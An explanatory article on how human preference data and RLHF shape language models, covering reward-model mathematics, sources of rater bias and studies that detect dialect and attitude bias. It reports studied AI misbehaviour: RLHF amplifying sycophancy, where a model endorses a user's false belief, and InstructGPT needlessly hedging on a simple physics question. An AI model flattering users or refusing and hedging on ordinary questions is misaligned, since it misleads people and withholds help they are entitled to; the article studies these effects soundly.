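# When AI developers should override biased human preference data

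## How raters' judgments shape a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to continue text. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Much of this later training has relied on people's judgments. The developer pays people to compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better or less harmful one, then adjusts the model to produce responses more like the ones they picked. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who compare responses are called raters, annotators or labelers, and the records of their choices are called preference data.

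Raters' choices reflect more than considered opinion. Some come from prejudice or inattention, while others reflect who happened to be hired or values on which thoughtful people differ. A developer can defer to these judgments by letting them settle what the model does, or override them by deliberately departing from what the model would have learned from them. Whether an override makes sense depends a good deal on how training strengthens or weakens the judgments.

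### From two responses to a score

Developers collect comparisons because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. A rater typically sees a prompt with two responses and marks a preference on a scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by a researcher who has trained several open models, shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so raters must favor one response. Anthropic still reduced each rating to a single bit, chosen or rejected, before training, so the training data no longer distinguished slight preferences from strong ones.

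Raters can also rank several responses at once. To train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became standard, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses per prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

The developer then trains a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number. The link between that number and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

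P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A - r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z)).

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the loss -log sigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected) across all pairs. The loss on a pair is large when the model scores the rejected response higher, and minimizing the total makes the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the model.

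Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and 70 prefer A. The reward model records this vote only as a difference between two scores, r_A - r_B. The scores fit the votes when sigmoid(r_A - r_B) = 0.7, so the difference is ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

Real datasets almost never hold 100 votes on one pair. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by a single contractor, to save money. The reward model aggregates many thousands of these single votes on different prompts and learns which features of a response tend to win. If confident answers beat hedged ones 70 times in 100, other things being equal, the model learns to score confidence itself 0.85 higher, even on prompts that no rater ever saw. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, lists what that one score combines: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, but also the rater's psychology and culture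 and the interface.

### From a score to behaviour

In the last step the developer trains the language model to earn high scores. Left to itself, this step goes to an extreme. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, restates a theorem on the point: a model that maximises the score and nothing else gives the top-scoring response every time, however narrow its lead. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient, β, times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has drifted from another. The best solution to this compromise has a known form. The trained model gives each response with a probability proportional to

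(probability under the starting model) × e^(r/β).

With the 70-to-30 vote, a β of 0.25, and a starting model that produces A and B equally often, the odds of A against B after training are e^(0.85/0.25), which is the same as (70/30) to the fourth power, or about 30 to 1. The trained model gives A about 97% of the time and B only about 3%, although 30% of the raters preferred B.

The table applies the same formula to other votes and penalties. Each entry is the share of the time the trained model gives A, again from an even start.

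| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 97% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.6% | 99.9999% |

A β of 0.25 is mild by current standards. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the raters' proportions to between the 10th and 100th power. The table's top row matters most for bias. Suppose raters would split evenly on the merits, but an irrelevant feature, such as a flattering opening line, tips five in every hundred of them. The tilt is hardly visible in the data, but at a β of 0.1 the trained model flatters 88% of the time.

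These figures describe the mathematical optimum for two responses, which real training only approximates. They also assume that the starting model produces both responses equally often. If it had produced A just 1% of the time, the 70-to-30 vote with a β of 0.25 would raise that to about 23%, so the model would still usually give the minority's response. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) reported that in experiments on two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, training could even wipe out one side's preference, whatever the raters thought, when the starting model already strongly favored the other side's response.

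Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied the tendency of models to endorse a user's false belief. They proved that optimisation makes such a behaviour more common exactly when it correlates with high reward among the starting model's own responses (strictly, with the exponential of the scaled reward). Under light optimisation, agreement with the false belief spreads if responses that agree score higher on average than responses that correct it. Under heavy optimisation, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can make agreement more common even if the typical one scores badly. The effect fades when the starting model nearly always responds the same way whatever the user believes, because there is little to select from. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration tried. Shapira and colleagues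 trace the bias that optimisation amplifies to the preference data.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. It is designed to reach the same optimum, and Slocum and colleagues' formula covers it too.

### Noise, bias and difference in values

Exaggerating the majority's preference can be useful. Slocum and colleagues trained on a well-known Anthropic dataset in which raters disagree with each other 37% of the time, and they note that researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error. Where they are right, exaggerating the majority removes mistakes, as taking a vote would. Whether it corrects the data or distorts it therefore depends on why the raters disagreed. They might disagree for three different reasons, and judgments of harm provide an example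 of each.

Noise is variation with no consistent direction, such as slips and guesses. For example, a tired rater might mean to mark lock-picking instructions as the more harmful response but click the other one. The next slip is as likely to go the opposite way.

Judgments are biased when something that should not count under the standard being applied systematically influences them. For example, raters might be told to judge only the content of two responses that make the same angry complaint about a landlord, one in African American English and the other in standard American English. If they tend to mark the first as more threatening, dialect is biasing their judgments.

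Raters differ in values when they are informed and attentive but still disagree because they weigh things differently. For example, a response might tell an adult which doses of two recreational drugs are dangerous in combination. One careful rater finds the response harmful because it makes drug use easier. Another thinks refusing would be more harmful, because people will take the drugs anyway and some will die without the information. They still disagree after hearing each other's reasons.

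Calling an influence on raters a bias assumes, at least implicitly, a standard for what they were supposed to assess, and many of the arguments about bias start with that standard. Swearing is irrelevant when raters are judging whether a response could help someone commit a crime, but it should count when they are judging whether the response suits a homework helper for ten-year-olds.

The reward model has no access to the reasons for raters' votes. A vote of 70 to 30 for A over B produces a reward gap of 0.85 whether all the raters favour A but often click carelessly, the raters are evenly split on content but B's dialect pushes 20 of them towards A, or 70 people honestly prefer A and 30 honestly prefer B.

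Bias can enter preference data at several points. An individual rater may like long answers or judge a response by its first few words. Raters may also share a bias, which then looks like consensus. The InstructGPT raters, for example, were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models could predict the preferences of raters outside the training group, and accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. But those raters belonged to the same team, so the result is weak evidence about anyone else. Task conditions matter as well, including the wording of the instructions, the layout of the screen, and whether the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, which may invite flattery. Raters can also choose only among the responses the model produced, so the one they prefer may be wrong, but less wrong than the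 alternative. If the more accurate responses in a dataset also happen to be longer, a reward model can learn to reward length.

### Where developers already decide

Developers shape the result at nearly every stage, including developers who never think of themselves as correcting anyone. The main points of intervention are these:

- The choice of raters. OpenAI hired the InstructGPT contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, which partly measured their agreement with the researchers.
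- The instructions. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. It also told them to reward humility about what one can know, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why the model hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict accurately.
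- Quality filters. Lambert describes contracts in which a data vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early ones.
- The labels. In mathematics a developer can mark the correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected without asking a rater at all.
- The weights. Counting every vote equally is itself a weighting. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that raters from a minority group might count for more when a text mainly affects that group. They had also capped each customer at 200 prompts, which kept heavy users from dominating the data.
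- The reward. The developer sets β, and can add or subtract points for particular behaviours. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model.
- Written rules, which can guide raters or take over part of their work.

Only some of these are overrides. Flipping a label overrides a judgment that a rater has already made, while hiring one group of raters instead of another influences which judgments get made in the first place. Filters are harder to classify because the same deletion can remove a careless batch or an unpopular opinion.

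A developer cannot defer entirely to raters. Even a developer who never changes a label chooses who the raters are, what question they answer, and how much training exaggerates the result. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to their raters' preferences and also to their own, since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases. They added that the prompts aligned the model to the preferences of OpenAI's customers, who came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees.

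### How much human preference data still matters

Training has changed since InstructGPT in 2022, and RLHF is now one stage among several. Developers train reasoning and coding largely on tasks where a program can check the answer, and they use other models to write most of the example responses that human contractors once wrote. They still rely on human judgment where no program can check the answer, including for tone, helpfulness and much of what people mean by harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, still describes RLHF in terms of preferences, a reward model and penalised optimisation, where the reward comes from human judgment or a learned approximation of it.

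Developers often use another AI system in place of human raters. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a judgment by a strong model costs less than a cent. Open projects have mostly chosen the cheaper option. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the developers took the chosen responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model of the same family, without any human comparisons. Nvidia combines human comparisons bought from Scale AI with AI feedback. Developers also increasingly use written specifications. Anthropic generates preference data by asking a model which of two responses better fits a principle from its published constitution, and OpenAI has trained reasoning models to consult its written policies.

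Lambert reports that the largest developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, but that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown. In a 2025 account cited by Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI blamed a lapse in a model's behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals, which suggests that such signals still affect deployed systems.

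Replacing raters with a model doesn't remove bias either. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias. He also lists biases that human raters pass on to models, so human data probably has little bias only in comparison with AI data. His claim about AI data is better supported. AI judges tend to favour long responses and responses that resemble their own, and a judge with a fixed bias applies it to every pair it labels.

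## Detecting bias by changing the rater, the instructions or the text

A vote of 70 to 30 looks the same in the data whether it comes from prejudice, carelessness or principle. Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one possible influence, keeping the rest of the task the same, and checking whether the judgments change. They can tell raters something new about the text's author, use different raters, reword the instructions, rewrite the text in another dialect or change the raters' working conditions. Most of these methods come from research on hate speech, where raters label one post at a time instead of choosing between two responses. Researchers have since used some of these methods on reward models and on the AI judges that now replace many raters.

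### Telling raters who wrote the text

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reported that tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans, were more likely than other tweets to be labeled "offensive" or "abusive" in two widely used datasets. Raters might have misread the dialect, or the AAE tweets in the sample might have been ruder. An experiment helped distinguish between these explanations.

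Sap and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected five ratings of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. In the control condition, workers saw only the tweet. In the dialect condition, they also saw the tweet's likely dialect, which a statistical model had estimated, and a note that dialect can indicate the author's race. In the race condition, the instructions encouraged them to consider the author's likely race. All workers said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table gives the share who answered "yes" for the AAE tweets; "no" and "maybe" make up the rest.

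| Question | Control | Dialect | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |

If "maybe" counts as half a yes, the average answer about anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both the dialect and race conditions. The average for workers' own reactions fell from 0.33 to 0.25 in the race condition, but the smaller drop in the dialect condition was not statistically significant.

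The tweets were identical across conditions, so their wording can't explain the drop. If the standard is whether the author was being hostile, a natural interpretation is that workers in the control condition mistook ordinary features of AAE for hostility. But the extra information may also have been relevant evidence, because knowing who is speaking can change what a word means. Sap and colleagues point out that communities have reclaimed some slurs that are still offensive when outsiders use them. In that case, some of the control workers lacked information but weren't prejudiced. A developer who wants identical words to get identical labels whoever wrote them would instead consider the informed workers biased.

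The experiment also had limits. Three-quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and the dialect labels came from software that makes mistakes. The main results cover only AAE tweets, so they don't show whether a note about the author would make people more lenient about tweets in general.

### Comparing raters with different beliefs

Researchers can also keep the posts and the question the same and compare the raters. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE) without swearing or racist content, and five contained only swearing. The raters then answered questions about seven attitudes. The questions about racist beliefs came from an established psychological scale that measures denial of racial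 inequality and resentment of racial minorities.

Raters who scored higher on the racist beliefs scale rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist, with a correlation of -0.57, and the correlation with conservative politics was -0.44. For the AAE posts, the correlations were positive but very weak, at 0.09 for racist beliefs and 0.08 for conservatism, which fell just short of significance. Racist beliefs therefore account for about a third of the variation (the square of the correlation) in ratings of the anti-Black posts and less than 1% for the AAE posts. No attitude significantly predicted how offensive raters found the AAE posts.

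A second study was closer to ordinary labelling, with 173 raters and 571 posts, each rated by six people who varied in race and politics. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Conservative raters found AAE posts somewhat more offensive and more racist, while the link between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings for these posts fell just short of statistical significance. The AAE posts in this study could include swearing and slurs, and conservatives were especially likely to call a post racist if it contained a reclaimed form of the n-word. The evidence that raters' beliefs affect their judgments is strong for anti-Black posts but weak for AAE.

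Even the strong result is hard to classify as bias. One of the anti-Black posts reads "Anti-Black racism isn't that big of a deal", which is close to what the scale of racist beliefs measures. Someone who agrees with the post is unlikely to call it racist. A developer whose standard counts such statements as racist will conclude that these raters applied the standard wrongly, but the raters would probably say they disagree with the developer about what racism is.

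Sap and colleagues expected white raters to find AAE more offensive than Black raters did, but found no difference in either study. This suggests that hiring more Black raters would not have changed those labels. However, *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), a later study of other material, reported that Black participants rated comments as significantly more offensive than every other racial group did.

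Raters may differ in what they react to as well as in how easily they take offence, which would reconcile these results. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) takes this approach to 44,813 hate-speech ratings by white and non-white people. It treats differences between the groups as differences in which cues in a text go with high ratings, not as stable properties of the groups or of individual raters. The dataset behind those ratings has a hate-speech scale that adjusts for raters who are generally harsh or lenient. Such an adjustment would miss a rater who is too lenient about anti-Black posts and too harsh about AAE, because the two errors partly cancel out in the rater's average.

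*Personas with Attitudes* (2024) instead simulated the raters by having language models label posts while playing Black or conservative personas. The shifts in toxicity ratings were small and not always conclusive. The posts that the Black personas rated as less toxic by the widest margins all involved reclaimed uses of the n-word, which matches the human result. But simulated raters can't confirm that result, because a model may only have learned what people expect Black and conservative raters to say.

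Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, extended the comparison to reward models. They used conversations in which more than 1,500 participants around the world had rated chatbot responses, and measured how often nine reward models ranked pairs of responses the same way each participant had. For each model, they then calculated the gap in agreement between the groups it agreed with most and least. The gap was 8 to 16 percentage points when participants were grouped by religion, 4 to 8 by ethnicity and 1 to 6 by gender.

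These gaps probably overstate how differently the models serve each group. When many groups are compared, the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to be large even by chance, especially when some groups are small. One model's 10-point gap between religious groups was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues also measured agreement on each participant's own conversations, so the text changed along with the rater. A reward model might agree less with one group because that group asked about more contentious subjects.

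### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

Raters who share the same beliefs can answer differently if they understand the question differently. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling tasks, in which raters give their own views, from prescriptive ones, in which they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it. Many datasets were built without choosing between the two, so their labels are neither a survey of opinion nor the result of applying a consistent policy.

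To show how much the choice matters, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The table shows how often raters agreed. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
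|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Only the detailed guidelines increased agreement among raters. Raters given a formal-sounding question with a short definition agreed no more than those who gave their own opinions. They also disagreed about much the same posts, which suggests that they were giving their own opinions too.

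The result also helps separate noise from other kinds of disagreement. If every remaining disagreement in the group with guidelines was a slip, 93.7% agreement implies a slip rate of about 3%, because two raters who each slip independently with probability e disagree with probability 2e(1 - e). If the other groups were equally careful, most of their disagreement came from applying different standards rather than from slips. But people who have read a long set of guidelines may also pay more attention, so the groups may not have been equally careful.

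High agreement doesn't mean the labels are right. Raters instructed to treat non-standard grammar as a sign of hostility could agree just as much, and the bias would then be in the rule. A written rule at least lets outsiders see the standard and object to it, but even a long one has gaps. In 2021 a whistleblower released 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators, and Röttger and colleagues note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Raters fill such gaps with their own judgment, and implicit biases can persist even where the rule is explicit.

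A sharper test would combine the two kinds of task with a change of dialect. If raters judge AAE posts more harshly when giving their own views, but not under a rule that dialect doesn't count, they were using a different standard and could apply the developer's when asked. If the gap persists under the rule, they are failing to apply it, and the developer has a much stronger case for calling the gap a bias. Röttger and colleagues did not vary dialect, so their experiment can't show which would happen.

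### Rewriting the text in another dialect

Researchers can vary dialect directly by writing the same message in two dialects, called a counterfactual pair, and comparing the judgments. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 17 reward models in *Rejected Dialects*. They started from RewardBench, a public benchmark that gives a better and a worse response to each prompt, and removed the programming questions. They then translated the prompts and responses into AAE, which they call African American Language, using software that applies ten grammar rules and ten pronunciation rules. AAE speakers had checked the rules in earlier research.

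All 17 reward models picked the better response less often after translation from mainstream English into African American English (AAE). Their accuracy on the original text ranged from 70% to 89%. It fell by about 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one case, the prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. The reward model correctly preferred a refusal in mainstream English, but in AAE it preferred a response that supplied a PIN.

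Mire and colleagues also compared each model's scores for the same response in the two dialects, whether the response was good or bad. On the machine-translated text, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They repeated the comparison on real AAE from social media and transcribed speech, which people had translated into mainstream English. On those pairs, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAE significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference.

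This mixed result weakens the conclusion considerably. The first comparison shows that the reward models give lower scores to the translation software's output, which may differ from what AAE speakers write. In one translated response, for example, the assistant asks a user to "uploat" some blood test results. A reward model could score that response lower because of the typo, even if it had no preference about AAE. The direction of translation may matter too. The mainstream version was the original in the machine-translated pairs, but the AAE version was the original in the human-written pairs. A model that favoured original text over rewritten text would therefore prefer mainstream English in the first set and AAE in the second. This roughly matches the overall pattern, but it doesn't fit the six models that preferred mainstream English in both sets.

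The human-written pairs are a poor fit for reward models, which expect a prompt. Most of the pairs are social media posts, so Mire and colleagues had to use an empty prompt. They also found that nine of the models gave human-written texts lower scores the more closely the texts resembled AAE. That supports their conclusion a little, but the texts also differ in subject and tone. The drop in accuracy is consistent in direction, but it comes entirely from machine-translated text and depends on the assumption that the better response is still better after translation. Settling the matter would take preference data that AAE speakers wrote themselves, with prompts and paired responses in both dialects.

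In a third test, the reward models scored replies in mainstream English higher than replies in AAE even when the prompt was in AAE, and by about as much as when the prompt was in mainstream English. Training on such scores would steer a chatbot away from answering in the user's dialect. Whether that is a bias depends partly on what AAE speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Mire and colleagues conclude that AAE speakers should have a say in how such systems respond.

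A useful control is to test whether other unusual text has the same effect as a dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) used such controls to study stereotypes in language models. One experiment compared "finna", a word from African American English (AAE), with "fixin to", a variant typical of the southern United States. The paper concluded that a general dislike of dialects or non-standard English did not explain the stereotypes. The models in these control experiments, GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, were small and are now old, but the same method would work on reward models. If random misspellings lowered scores as much as AAE did, dialect would be a poor explanation for the drop.

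Developers who replace human raters with AI judges need to test the judges too. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on the same texts in African American English (AAE) and standard American English. Each model repeatedly answered yes-or-no questions about 15 pairs of self-introductions and 20 pairs of messages. Eighteen of the 19 models were more likely to call the AAE messages toxic, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 were less likely to call the AAE introductions professional in tone, by an average of 77 points.

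The gap in toxicity is the clearer sign of bias, because the two versions make the same statements. Törnberg argues that the gap in professional tone has no linguistic basis either, because AAE has consistent rules. It does, but someone who asks whether a text sounds professional may want to know how a typical employer would react. The models could be predicting that reaction correctly, in which case the prejudice would be the employer's. Törnberg also collected more than 144,000 answers, but they all concern only 35 pairs, which he made by adding features of AAE to a text.

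Tests of this kind can detect only judgments that change when they shouldn't. A reward model that gave every response the same score would show no dialect gap. Developers therefore also need pairs in which the judgment should change. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes several from HateCheck, a public set of test cases for hate-speech detectors. In one pair, "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless and "That's only natural for a queer like you" is an attack. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work at the company Tuteliq, tested five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages on contrasts between harmful and harmless uses of similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than native speakers. The researchers also warn that making a system less sensitive, to stop it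 flagging a dialect by mistake, can leave speakers of that dialect less protected from abuse.

### Changing the conditions of work

The same rater may judge the same text differently at the end of a long shift or after an hour of reading about suicide. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to look for such effects. It sets out a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but reports no data.

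One hypothesis is that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over responses that move on to practical help. To illustrate the possible size of the effect with made-up numbers, suppose raters produce 20% of the comparisons while under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. That response's overall share of the vote then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. If raters would otherwise have split evenly, it now wins 53% of the time, which gives it a reward advantage of about 0.12. With a penalty β of 0.1 and a starting model that gives both responses equally often, a fully optimised model would give the comforting response about 77% of the time.

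Hiring more raters doesn't remove a shift of this kind if the new ones work under the same conditions, and it may not add much information. When judgments within each group of n raters have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judgments is the actual number divided by 1 + (n - 1)ρ. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, the divisor is 20.9, so they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate AI responses, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose 0.1 only as an illustration. Checking the reward model against more judgments from the same workforce wouldn't reveal the problem, because those judgments would share the bias.

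A developer with the right records could test whether psychological strain affects raters' judgments. If it does, preferences should drift as a session goes on and as a rater sees more disturbing prompts, even after the developer accounts for changes in subject, model and instructions. Stable preferences would count against the hypothesis. This test needs data on individual raters, which companies rarely release. The best evidence that working with disturbing material causes psychological strain comes from content moderators, who look at violent and abusive material all day. Much less is known about people who compare chatbot responses.

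The planned pilot would study models instead of raters, so it wouldn't need private data. It would give 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, to three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, from successive stages of its training. It would measure how quickly and strongly each version offers comfort. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that this can't show whether strain among raters caused any differences. A company may have made its model warm on purpose, for instance. For Tulu 3 8B, GPT-4o rather than human raters supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons. They suggest controlled experiments on raters in neutral and stressful conditions as a better test, but deliberately distressing people would need ethical review.

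### From a changed judgment to its cause

Among these studies, the one by Röttger and colleagues supports the strongest causal claim. They assigned raters at random, so apart from chance, the difference in agreement must come from what they gave each group to read. Researchers can't assign racist beliefs at random, and Sap and colleagues report that some of the attitudes they measured correlate strongly with demographics. An association with one attitude may therefore reflect age, upbringing or another belief. A developer can still learn from such comparisons that a different group of raters would have produced different labels, but not that changing a rater's beliefs would change that rater's judgments.

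Raters who are told about an author's race may also guess what the experiment is about and answer as they think they should. Sap and colleagues raise this possibility, citing research on people's motivation not to seem prejudiced. A worker who still found a tweet offensive might answer "no" after reading a note about race. The results don't show how often this happened. In the dialect condition, workers' answers about whether a tweet could offend anyone changed more than their answers about whether it offended them. They may have learned that the language was normal among its speakers while still disliking it, or they may have become more careful about what they told the researchers.

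Adding AAE tweets that are clearly abusive would help distinguish these explanations. Workers who have learned to read the dialect better should still mark those tweets as offensive, while workers who are trying not to look prejudiced might let some of them through. Researchers could also hide the purpose of the experiment by listing race among several details about the tweet's author. If the notes mainly make raters cautious, a developer who uses them when collecting training data will replace one bias with another, and the reward model will learn to overlook abuse in AAE.

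Counterfactual pairs largely avoid the problem if each human rater sees only one version of each text, because nothing then draws attention to the comparison. When the judge is a reward model, a well-made pair can show that dialect changes the score, but not where the model acquired that tendency. Mire and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops partly because the preference datasets contain so little AAE. Prejudiced raters could cause a similar drop, as could the text used to pretrain the underlying language model. To isolate the raters' contribution, a developer could train two reward models on the same pairs of responses, one with labels from raters who know the dialect and the other with labels from raters who don't.

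AI judges can also show no bias against a group on the tests that people are most likely to run, yet still be biased against it. In a separate experiment, Törnberg took 211 short biographies and changed only the person's name. All 19 models were more likely to call someone hireable if the name was typical of Black or Arab people rather than white people, by an average of 3 points for Black names and 8 for Arab names. Studies of human employers have found the opposite. Törnberg suggests that developers over-corrected for a form of discrimination that is well known and easy to check, although he didn't examine how the models were trained. When AAE was the only clue to race, the same models were less likely to call the person hireable, by an average of 31 points.

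## Detecting bias in preference data already collected

A developer who buys or downloads a preference dataset can't change the instructions raters were given or hire different raters. The dataset contains prompts, pairs of responses and the raters' choices, often with little information about the raters. The obvious check for bias is to pick a feature, such as length or flattery, and see whether raters preferred responses with more of it. This only finds biases someone has already thought of. Two newer methods use the data itself to identify which features to check.

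### Turning pairs of responses into features

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) list the ways paired responses differ before looking at which responses the raters chose.

The first step is to convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting response B's embedding from response A's gives a new list that represents how the two responses differ. A program can use this list to predict which response people chose, but a person can't tell from the numbers what the differences are.

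To make the 1,536 numbers readable, Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to compress a list of numbers and then rebuild it. Theirs compresses the list to 32 numbers, of which on average only four can be nonzero for a given pair. The network rebuilds the original list by adding up a few fixed patterns, each scaled by one of the nonzero numbers. Because it can use so few patterns for each pair, it rebuilds the lists most accurately by learning patterns that recur across many pairs, such as the difference between a response with emojis and one without. Each of the 32 numbers is called a feature, and its sign shows which response has more of whatever the feature tracks.

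Nobody yet knows what each feature tracks, so the researchers give GPT-5 five pairs in which a feature is strong and have it describe the difference between the responses in a phrase. GPT-5 mini then receives the phrase, but not the feature's values, and marks which response fits the phrase better in each of 300 other pairs. The researchers try five phrases per feature and keep the one whose marks correlate best with the feature's values. If that correlation isn't statistically significant, they drop the feature. About 20 of the 32 features survive in a typical dataset. Only about five survived when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data that, unlike the autoencoder, doesn't limit how many patterns each pair uses.

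A surviving description can still be imprecise. The average correlation was only 0.33, so a description like "refuses user's request" may cover only part of what a feature responds to. Movva and colleagues advise developers to treat the descriptions as a starting point and read the underlying pairs.

The raters' choices come in at the last step, a regression for each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(a + b × feature + c × difference in length).

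The coefficient b measures how well the feature predicts the choice among pairs with the same difference in length. Without the length term, the coefficient for a feature such as "gives a detailed explanation" would partly reflect raters' general liking for long answers. The researchers then convert b into a change in win rate, which is how often a response wins when it has the feature minus how often it wins when the other response does. If refusing lowers the win rate by 31 points and the two positions are otherwise equivalent, the refusing response wins about 35% of the time and the other about 65%.

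The first steps don't require the raters' choices, so a developer can use them before paying for any labels to check which preferences a dataset could reveal. If both responses in every pair assume secular values, no number of raters can show whether people prefer secular or traditional ones. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment, two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. The responses in PRISM came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they answer at all. For Community Alignment, a single model was told to write four responses with "diverse values", and these differ more in content, for example by recommending luxury or budget travel.

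### What the raters rewarded

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. The table shows some of the larger effects. LMArena is a public website where visitors submit their own prompts to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's early dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and PKU-SafeRLHF is a later safety dataset.

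| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | -31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual descriptions | -14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | -14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | -14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | -34 |
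| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | -14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | -8 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | -48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | -34 |

LMArena's visitors tended to vote against refusals, while the raters for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF preferred responses that did not comply with harmful requests. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had usually refused a sexual or otherwise toxic request, and the visitor almost always voted for the other model. Movva and colleagues call these votes misaligned and found that reversing the labels on such pairs produced a safer reward model.

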